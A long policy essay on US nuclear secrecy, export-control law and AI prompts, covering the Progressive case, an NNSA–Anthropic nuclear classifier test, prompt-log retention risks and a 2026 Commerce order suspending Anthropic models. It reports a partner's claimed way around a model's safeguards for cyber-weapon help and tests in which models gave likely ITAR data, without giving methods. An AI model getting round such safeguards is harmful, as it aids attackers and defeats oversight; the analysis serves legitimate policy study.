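US law is strictest about nuclear weapons. Most secret government information became secret because an official decided it should be, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information counts as *Restricted Data* because of its subject. The Energy Department's rules on eCFR define Restricted Data as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), or using that material to produce energy, unless the department has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it can qualify even if its author has no security clearance and never saw a secret document.

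The rules are a little less strict than the nickname suggests. The department presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified until its head of classification decides. But if someone in the United States produced the information privately, without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify it, and must do so in writing, according to the eCFR. A private physicist with a new idea about weapons could therefore be unsure of its legal status until one of those two officials reviewed it.

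A leak doesn't automatically declassify Restricted Data. People with access to the data are also not allowed to confirm or correct what they read about it in the open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the original text by showing which parts are right.

Under that rule, a weapons scientist who told a public chatbot that the third step of its answer was wrong would reveal something without typing any part of a design. The department's rules also allow for classification by compilation, in which individually harmless pieces become secret when combined. An agent that gathers thirty documents into one prompt could produce such a compilation without its user noticing.

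### Part 810

Separate Energy Department rules, known as part 810, govern unclassified nuclear know-how. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration explains them in *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016). The rules cover reactors, nuclear fuel and uranium enrichment, and they apply to training and consulting as well as documents. Like the deemed export rule, they also cover sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States.

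Companies need no advance approval for many transfers to countries on an official list, though they have to report them. The list reached 51 destinations this year, according to NNSA's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). Transfers involving enrichment, fuel reprocessing or heavy water production need individual approval for every country, including close allies.

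Part 810 excludes public information and fundamental research. Its rule for people with several nationalities differs from those of both main export regimes, because the department considers every foreign citizenship a person currently holds. If the manufacturer's Chinese-born metallurgist had given up Chinese citizenship, they would count as Canadian under Part 810 but still as Chinese under the ITAR.

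NNSA wrote its guidance before commercial chatbots existed. A reactor company that sends a maintenance manual to an American provider is probably in much the same position as the turbine manufacturer under the EAR, where the risk is that a foreign employee of the provider reads it. Part 810 has no minimum quantity, so one controlled paragraph in a long prompt is enough to bring the prompt under the rule. A company that isn't sure can ask NNSA, which normally replies within 30 days.

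No US statute makes a pathogen method or a software flaw secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Extending the nuclear model to those fields would raise a constitutional objection that a court has examined only once in a case about nuclear secrets.

### The *Progressive* case

A *prior restraint* is a government order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. The relevant exception is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin.

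Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine sent the Energy Department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, the government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish those parts.

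The defendants argued that Morland had used only public information. The government replied that public facts could become dangerous when combined. Warren found that the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill Morland needed to pick out the relevant facts. He didn't think anyone could build a bomb from the article, since that takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on dead ends.

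His central argument was about the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, a later court or legislature could repair the damage to press freedom, but if he wrongly let it publish, the result could be nuclear war, which nobody could repair. He compared the article to reports of wartime troop movements, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government could keep out of print.

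This argument has no obvious limit. Almost any restriction looks justified if the imagined harm is mass death and the judge doesn't have to say how likely it is. Warren wrote in some of his findings that the article could speed up another country's work, and in one that publication would do so, causing immediate and irreparable damage. But he never estimated how likely a faster weapons programme was to end in nuclear war, which was the harm his argument depended on.

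The order also achieved little beyond a six-month delay. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers published the secret information, the government gave up, and the magazine printed the article in November. Morland's article had been due in the May issue. Since then only India and North Korea have announced hydrogen bomb tests, roughly two and four decades later. That suggests the article didn't make building a bomb much easier, though nobody outside those programmes knows what their scientists read.

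Because the government dropped the case, no higher court reviewed the decision, and it doesn't bind other judges. Warren relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act, although he said he would have granted the order without it. A government trying to stop a biologist from publishing would have no comparable statute.

### What the case means for prompts

A First Amendment problem arises if the government requires permission before a scientist may describe certain work to a model. It does not arise when an employer forbids its staff to send something to a model, or when a provider refuses a request on its own initiative. No court has decided whether typing to a model is speech, but courts would probably treat a permission requirement as a restriction on the content of speech, which survives only if it is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling purpose.

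A rule about prompts would still be easier to defend than the order against *The Progressive*, because a prompt goes to one company that the government can identify rather than to the public. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even with training in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups in the case were about to attack. A rule that hazardous biological data may go only to providers meeting a security standard wouldn't stop anyone from publishing, and would look more like the Pentagon's rule on CUI than like censorship.

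The Atomic Energy Act itself may not penalize an honest user. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, its penalties apply to someone who shares Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that it will be used that way. A physicist asking an American company's model for help would normally have neither that intent nor that reason to believe. But Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren seemed to take the "reason to believe" as given once he found the information dangerous, so the physicist couldn't count on that defence.

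Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right tool. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. They suggest that if an ordinary student could do that without AI, governments might do better to intervene after someone has the knowledge.

Technical knowledge alone is not enough to build a nuclear weapon, because a designer still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments can guard those. Secrecy matters more for software, where an attacker who knows the flaw needs only a computer. Biology probably falls in between, since laboratory skill and materials still matter. Yet US law does less to require secrecy in software and biology than in nuclear weapons.

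### People with good reasons to send them

Most people who send a model detailed hazardous knowledge are probably doing legitimate work, because few other people have it. A biologist developing a vaccine, for example, has to discuss the pathogen. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes access to Claude Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, which are also the fields where safety software is most likely to flag legitimate work.

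Companies that look for flaws in their own products are another case. FIS, whose software moves money for banks, told Anthropic that it was testing Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access so they can find and fix weaknesses. Any serious flaw found would endanger the banks and their customers as well as FIS. FIS now plans to keep the retained data in its own account.

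Security researchers customarily report flaws like this to the maker privately and wait, often for 90 days, before they publish. A researcher who asks a model for help also discloses the flaw to the AI provider before there is a fix, and the maker has no say in it.

Safety testers' job involves sending prompts that look like an attacker's. When Anthropic put a new nuclear safety filter into use, it flagged deliberately alarming prompts from some of the company's own testers, who didn't know about the filter and had carried on testing.

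Weapons laboratories can't send their work to an ordinary provider, so they use computing authorised to handle secrets. In June NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with AWS, that it described as the first with enterprise authorisation to process secret Restricted Data. The service connects laboratories and factories that had worked on separate systems, and it will run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI.

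CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that such partnerships spread sensitive data among more organisations, some with weaker security than others. The classified systems stay on closed networks, but the AI work around them, such as preparing data and training models, often happens in less protected environments. A scientist who would never put a weapon design into a public chatbot might put a related but unclassified simulation into one of these environments.

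### Testing a model without spreading the hazard

Someone has to check whether a model has dangerous knowledge, but an expert who marks its answers reveals which ones are correct. The ban on commenting in nuclear work addresses the same problem.

Anthropic and NNSA dealt with this problem by moving the model into a top secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been testing Claude there since April of that year, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. Government experts could ask Claude anything and judge its answers without the questions or answers reaching Anthropic's ordinary systems.

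After about a year of testing, the two organisations built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. According to Anthropic, they worked in this order:

1. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, written so that Anthropic's staff could legally see it.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the filter.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, so that neither side had to hand over government secrets or real users' conversations.
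4. NNSA compared the filter's verdicts with the expected ones, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

The filter caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which implies that about 73% of the test prompts were worrying. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a filter with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still flag none of them by chance. In real use, where worrying prompts are rare, most flags would be false alarms even at a much lower rate. The filter did wrongly flag some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system cleared by reviewing groups of flagged conversations together.

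The artificial prompts protected both sides' secrets but were somewhat unrealistic. Anthropic found that real conversations fell into grey areas more often than its test prompts had, though it says the filter still worked well.

### Deciding what to publish about the tests

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so laboratories decide for themselves how much to reveal about their tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, suggests three levels of reporting in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

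| Who may see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The research question, the general method, overall results, the study's limits, and a sample question with hazardous details removed |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Full descriptions of how an attack might happen, detailed methods and detailed results |
| Only the people who need it to act | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, and private sets of test questions |

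The Forum would allow wider sharing of a weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. It also suggests removing details from sample questions, such as the name of the virus. The same technique would help the manufacturer's security team, because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker who doesn't know which product it is in. Removing names worked badly for the blade sheet because the valuable part was the method. It would also fail for the security team if they pasted in enough code for a reader to recognise the software.

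Withholding the questions makes a test hard to check. If a company reports that its model scored 40% on a private set, nobody outside can tell whether the questions were difficult or sensible. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, for what companies should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Under the Forum's scheme, trusted outsiders could see the detailed methods. This is probably the best available substitute for publication, as long as the company doesn't choose only outsiders who are friendly to it.

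The Forum also reports that some experts think companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and may withhold more when a test shows that it has one. The public would then learn least about the models with dangerous abilities. Readers could also infer a bad result from an unusually short report, unless companies made all these reports equally detailed.

The prompts used in testing need the same care as the published results. If a company sends its private test questions through an ordinary account that keeps logs for 30 days, the provider has a copy of material that the Forum would not share even with trusted networks.

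### Logs as a collection of hazardous material

Providers argue that keeping logs lets them detect misuse spread over many requests. This argument is stronger for mass harm than it was for trade secrets, because the logs protect outsiders who never agreed to the risk. However, the logs also gather hazardous material in one place.

Safety software makes the problem worse by gathering hazardous prompts into a smaller archive. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reported in June that the two-year limit on flagged conversations also applied to Mythos-class models, so the riskiest material could be kept longest. If one prompt in a million contains something hazardous, and the software flags one prompt in a thousand, including 95% of the hazardous ones, a thief reading the ordinary logs at random would go through about a million prompts to find a hazardous one. In the flagged archive, the thief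 would go through only about 1,050.

The material worth stealing from prompt logs comes mainly from honest experts, although the logs are meant to catch people trying to learn how to make weapons. A biologist's prompts contain unpublished results, and a security researcher's contain working descriptions of unpatched flaws. Someone who wants a weapon and doesn't know how to make one mostly asks questions, and the model's replies should mostly be refusals.

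Anthropic's temporary offer of zero data retention excludes Mythos, so by default Anthropic keeps prompts from some of those experts, the people most likely to send something hazardous, for at least 30 days. There is a reason to keep them, since Mythos is also the model that could do the most damage if misused. A partner can avoid Anthropic's retention by keeping the records in its own cloud account, if Anthropic has offered it that option.

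Storing records with customers makes at least one leak more likely, which matters more for dangerous knowledge than for trade secrets. If one provider holds everything and has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, there is a 1% chance that all of it leaks. If 100 customers each hold their own share and face the same 1% risk, the expected amount stolen is the same, but the chance that at least one store leaks rises to 63%. The two arrangements are about equally bad for trade secrets, but a single leak of knowledge that could cause mass harm might be enough to cause it.

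This calculation leaves out existing copies. A laboratory working on a dangerous pathogen already has the results on its own computers, so a log in its own well-protected account adds little risk, while a log at the provider gives attackers a second target. Storage with the customer is therefore better for vetted experts. It is a poor choice for unknown members of the public, because their prompts mostly contain questions and they would receive the alerts about themselves.

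A single retention period also suits these hazards poorly. If a researcher sends a provider a software flaw that the maker fixes after 90 days, the ordinary log is deleted two months before the fix, while a flagged copy kept for two years remains for about 21 months after it. A flagged pathogen method is probably as dangerous at the end of those two years as at the start. Providers could keep flagged biological text for a much shorter time than flagged code, and after that retain only the verdict and the account's identity. An investigator would then have less evidence a year later, and an innocent biologist would have less to support an appeal.

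## When access to a model is treated as an export

A model's reply can give controlled information to someone who never had it. Suppose the Chinese-born metallurgist at the turbine manufacturer asks the company's assistant why fighter blades keep cracking, and the reply includes an ITAR-controlled casting schedule. The metallurgist learns as much as if a colleague had read the process sheet aloud. In June 2026 the US government went further. For 18 days it required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, whatever they wanted to ask.

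The government has a much better case for treating a particular answer as an export than for treating access to a model as one, and the two are separate legal questions.

### Controlled information in an answer

The ITAR defines technical data, and the EAR defines technology, by what the information is useful for, not by who or what produced it. A schematic for a missile guidance system is therefore controlled whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, makes this argument on behalf of the Law Reform Institute, a US policy group that also tested whether models produce such information.

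The institute worked with an expert who used to help the State Department decide which items the ITAR cover. They tested publicly available models from four leading US developers on several categories of the US Munitions List, the department's list of defence articles. They asked plain questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The institute won't say which categories, because that would show people where to look.

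The institute calls the test a proof of concept. It didn't measure how often the models gave such answers, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. Accuracy also matters legally, since a wrong casting temperature is arguably not information required to make a blade. The result depends on one expert's reading of the rules, and the State Department might have disagreed about some of the answers. The test is good evidence that the problem exists, but it gives little idea of how large it is. The institute asked plain questions, and a determined user would probably get more out of the models.

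### Who would be the exporter

Just Security concludes that when a user in China asks a model for the guidance schematic, the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access, at least if one company did both. The user can't be the exporter because the user is the person receiving the schematic. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of the item. The provider fits that description fairly well because it decides who gets an account and what its filters block. Because civil liability doesn't depend on fault, a provider could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

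Strict enforcement on this basis could lead to very large penalties. Suppose a provider sends 100 million replies a day to foreign users and one in a million contains ITAR technical data. That is 100 violations a day, and at the 2025 maximum of about $1.27 million each, the penalties could reach $127 million a day. The number of replies and the share containing technical data are both guesses, and regulators seldom ask for the maximum, but a provider that took the law literally would have to plan for penalties on roughly this scale.

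The turbine manufacturer could be an exporter too. If the assistant used the fighter sheet on the company's own drive to answer the metallurgist, the company has released that sheet to a foreign employee. If the model worked out the schedule from what it learned in training, responsibility is less clear, because the provider supplied the information but the company gave the metallurgist the account.

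### Why "it's all public anyway" doesn't settle it

Models learn largely from public text, which neither regime controls, so much of what a model can explain about jet engines can be shared anywhere. Just Security accepts this but argues that it doesn't cover every answer a model gives.

A model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, and produce something that no source contains. Judge Warren accepted a similar argument about Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. The argument is persuasive when a model works out something new, such as a cooling-hole layout for an alloy nobody has written about. It is less persuasive when the model only gathers public facts, because the export rules contain no clear test for when a collection of uncontrolled facts becomes controlled.

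The ITAR are also stricter than the EAR about what counts as public, because they list particular channels, such as bookshops and public libraries. A model could repeat a website passage that is "published" under the EAR but not in the "public domain" under the ITAR.

An answer is not published just because anyone can use the model. Publication means making something available to the public, and the reply goes to one person. This seems right for a reply that nobody else has seen, but the distinction is weaker if everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer.

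Somebody would therefore have to check whether the exclusion applies to each answer, which can take an expert hours. The provider would also need to know each user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. In Just Security's example, an answer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada could be a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and the government might forbid it altogether for a Russian in Russia.

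A provider could avoid the risk by refusing to answer questions on whole subjects, but the two regimes cover so much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing that it would turn away many students and engineers. Foreign customers could switch to Chinese models, whose makers face no comparable restrictions.

AI laboratories can comply more easily when the users are their own staff. Foreign employees may use unreleased models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards, so a deemed export is quite possible. But a laboratory knows its employees' nationalities and can log their prompts, so it can write a technology control plan much like the turbine manufacturer's.

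The institute wants the government to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, tolerate some failures elsewhere, and consider what foreign models can already do. When the Commerce Department acted over concerns about hacking, it put export controls on two entire models.

### The order and the letter

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. The official White House text opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, developers could voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release. The order also called for classified tests run by the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The president had earlier dropped a plan for a 90-day window, and the final order ruled out compulsory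 licensing.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and the requirement included deemed exports (News Times 2026, reprinting Bloomberg's report). HSF Kramer, a law firm, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

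Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the order as covering every "foreign national", including the company's own employees. That is slightly broader than the letter's wording, since a green-card holder is a foreign national but not a foreign person. The difference didn't matter that evening because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was testing the models.

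The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a working cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

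Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reported that the partner was said to be Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, wouldn't confirm to Congress that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He then said that another part of the Commerce Department carries out such evaluations (S&P Global, 2026).

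On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes it as ending the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff were also exempt. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Anthropic had addressed the risks that led to the shutdown. Fable 5, the model that ordinary businesses used, remained unavailable.

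Four days later, a third letter lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026) found that global access was restored on 1 July.

| Date | What Commerce required | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No special licence | Fable 5: any customer. Mythos 5: approved partners |
| 12 June | A licence for any foreign person to get either model | No customers |
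| 26 June | The same, except for listed partners and certain staff using Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5: no customers |
| 30 June | No special licence | Fable 5: customers worldwide from the next day. Mythos 5: approved partners |

HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company collects this information, it could comply with a similar letter by cutting off only foreign persons. At the turbine manufacturer, engineers with green cards would keep access to the model, but the metallurgist would lose it.

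### The grounds Commerce gave

Lutnick's order was an *is-informed letter*, in which the Commerce Department tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions.

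Section 744.22 of the EAR, a rule against helping foreign military intelligence, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick cited this risk in the letter. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person in every country.

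The mismatch makes some sense. If Anthropic couldn't distinguish a Canadian programmer from a Chinese intelligence officer using a Canadian address, a ban on China alone would have been easy to evade. But that reasoning doesn't apply to the British government's testers or Anthropic's own engineers, because Anthropic knew who they were. Rozenshtein points out that banning foreign staff could also have kept out people the company needed to fix the flaw.

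The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the act requires, before treating the models as an emerging technology. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published their letter. Kessler later said that the department's is-informed letter hadn't gone through interagency review and didn't need to. That may be right for is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't fully answer the members' question about this act.

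The letter also left unclear what the controlled technology was. Under the EAR, technology has to relate to some other item, and Lutnick didn't name one. The regulation's list of examples includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before today's chatbots existed.

Commerce would have had a stronger case for controlling the *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 put some weights on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped it. Controlling the weights also wouldn't stop a foreign customer from using Anthropic's model, because customers never receive them.

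### Whether using a model is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main objection to the letter. A deemed export requires a release that reveals the technology to someone. A person who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets a reply but does not see the model's weights, design or source code, so using Fable does not release the model's technology.

Commerce could respond that the user might obtain controlled information by asking the model for it. But BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and most of the answers Commerce was worried about did not exist on the day of the letter.

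The article also compares models with ordinary software. The deemed export rule leaves out compiled programs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code. Similarly, in *distillation*, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If the chance of laborious copying doesn't make handing over a compiled program a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make a chat session one.

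BIS has also told cloud companies for years that remote use is not an export, in advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In 2009 it reasoned that a company renting out computing power provides a service and sends its customer no controlled item. In 2011 it added that such a company didn't need deemed export licences for the foreign administrators who look after its servers. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau has consistently held that remote use of software isn't an export unless the customer also receives technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

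An advisory opinion isn't a regulation, and the bureau can change its position. It would normally be expected to explain why, though, and companies that built their businesses on the old position could fairly complain if they learned about the change from a private letter to someone else.

Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items covered by the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is useful evidence but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to clear up a doubt, and one chamber's vote doesn't settle what an existing statute means.

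The argument also affects prompts. The turbine manufacturer can send its airliner sheet to an American provider with foreign employees because a foreign employee who could open the log, but doesn't, has not received the sheet. If Commerce established that being able to question a model releases whatever the model might reveal, it would be harder to explain why being able to open the log doesn't release the sheet. Many prompts containing controlled technology would then become deemed exports as soon as they reached the provider.

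### The government's best case

The strongest argument for the letter is that the cloud opinions addressed a different kind of service. A customer who rents a server supplies the data and gets back the result of a calculation, while a customer who asks a model how to break into a power company's network gets know-how from the provider. On this view, a provider whose model explains a controlled technique to a foreign person is exporting technology in the ordinary sense, just as an American engineer would be by explaining it over the phone to a caller in Beijing.

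The military-intelligence rule also covers risk, so Commerce can act before a model gives a controlled answer. Neither the department nor the provider can read every reply in advance, and Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks doesn't seem possible today. Once a foreign intelligence service has a method of attack, nobody can take it back. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless describes the government's case as stopping the deemed export first and arguing over the technical merits later.

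The 2018 act partly supports this approach, since it lists telling a person that a licence is needed as one form of interim control. The principle that governments may stop a dangerous release isn't in dispute. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside testing shows to be unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

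This is a good argument for controlling certain answers, and perhaps for a short emergency stop while officials examine a serious flaw, but a poor one for the letter Commerce sent, which applied equally to a Canadian lawyer asking for help with a contract and a spy asking for an exploit. Lutnick could have required Anthropic to block a defined kind of hacking help for foreign users. The dispute would then have been over whether Anthropic's filters worked.

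The case also depends on how much the stop prevented. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, a foreign intelligence service lost little on 12 June. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. This suggests that either the danger was smaller than Sacks described or the government was singling out a company it was already fighting in court over military use of Claude. The letter was easier to justify if the partner's technique unlocked much more than Anthropic saw. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

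### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its product ran on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because competitors could pull ahead while it waited. Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and planned to seek an order suspending it in the meantime.

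Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and other statutes, including the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The president cannot use that law to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion claimed that a model's output counts as such material.

Legion would have had a difficult case even with good arguments about the meaning of "export". The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company usually has to show that the department acted outside its powers altogether or broke the Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security.

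Legion dropped the suit after access came back, so no judge decided any of this. Its lawyers confirmed the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. Her client lost access in the shutdown, but she is right that the legal position hasn't changed. A control that lasts 18 days will usually be over before a court can rule on it, so Commerce could send similar letters several times without having to defend its theory.

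Developers will probably take the possibility seriously. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the route in the June order. That route is formally voluntary, but the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the directive the pre-clearance regime that the order had disclaimed.

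### The rule on remote use of chips

Five months before the letter, the Commerce Department had dealt with remote access differently. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, it reviews sales of certain advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists safeguards on remote access among the conditions sellers must meet.

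The licence applies to the chip. Shipping the chip to a data centre is an export in the ordinary sense, and Commerce can consider who will use the chip remotely when it decides whether to allow the shipment.

Under this approach, Commerce doesn't need to claim that a Chinese researcher exports anything, or receives an export, by logging in. The rule is therefore compatible with the cloud opinions, and it doesn't support the theory behind the letter to Anthropic. The department may prefer legally safer approaches when it has time to write a general rule, but this one decision is weak evidence of that, since hardware controls are also easier to enforce.

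Commerce could treat models in a similar way only if something left the country. If Anthropic copied a model's weights to a data centre in Japan, the department could require a licence for the transfer and set conditions on who may use the model there. It would first have to put the weights under export control, now that the 2025 rule is gone. When a model on servers in Virginia answers questions from Tokyo, only the prompt and the reply cross the border.

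The department has several other options. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the control list, 0Y521, in which Commerce could publish the abilities that worry it, so that every developer would know the threshold. That would be much fairer than a private letter, but it would still need a theory of what counts as exporting a model that stays in the country. Sanctions law covers services directly, and the Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia, but the protection for informational materials would be an obstacle. The Remote Access Security Act would be the most direct solution, because Congress would have decided that remote use can require a licence, and a court could judge a letter like Lutnick's by whether it met the statute's conditions.

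## Deciding who may use the most capable models

Two months before Commerce's June letters, Anthropic was already choosing who could use its strongest security model. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run approval schemes for the abilities they consider most dangerous. These schemes resemble export licensing in that the provider asks who the applicant is and what the work is for, grants a limited permission, and monitors how the applicant uses it.

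### Anthropic's partners and verified users

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, with partners using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their own code. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

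Anthropic picked partners mainly by how much harm an attack on their software would do. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements before getting the model. Dragos, the company behind the canary experiment, joined to test its own products and agreed to contribute its findings to Anthropic's reports on the programme.

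A much wider route to access opened on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, each including recent Mythos models with some security filters relaxed. A freelance bug hunter on an ordinary paid plan can apply for the lowest tier. Approval doesn't relax the filters on biology, and Anthropic bans some uses at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

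Anthropic normally requires data retention for everyone in the programme, but an organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use all the programme's models for internal work with zero data retention (ZDR). This goes further than the company's general offer for Fable.

### OpenAI's programmes for security and biology

OpenAI's security scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue users get relaxed refusals on some models, but only organisations with Red get them on OpenAI's strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval, and the customer must connect from internet addresses it has registered. Even after approval, the relaxed mode stays off until an administrator enables it, and in the Codex app the user also has to switch it on.

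Individuals can get only Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and protect the account with a physical security key. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they must also pass a government ID check and know-your-customer checks like those a bank makes on new customers.

OpenAI has two schemes for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form and contract for organisations that want to use the company's general models for biological work. GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models built for the life sciences. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery for everyday science and Research for frontier work. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, presumably because it knows less about them.

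| Scheme | Who can apply | What the provider checks | What approval unlocks | What the provider logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID; for organisations, registration details and login security | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Prompts and replies, unless the organisation has an exemption |
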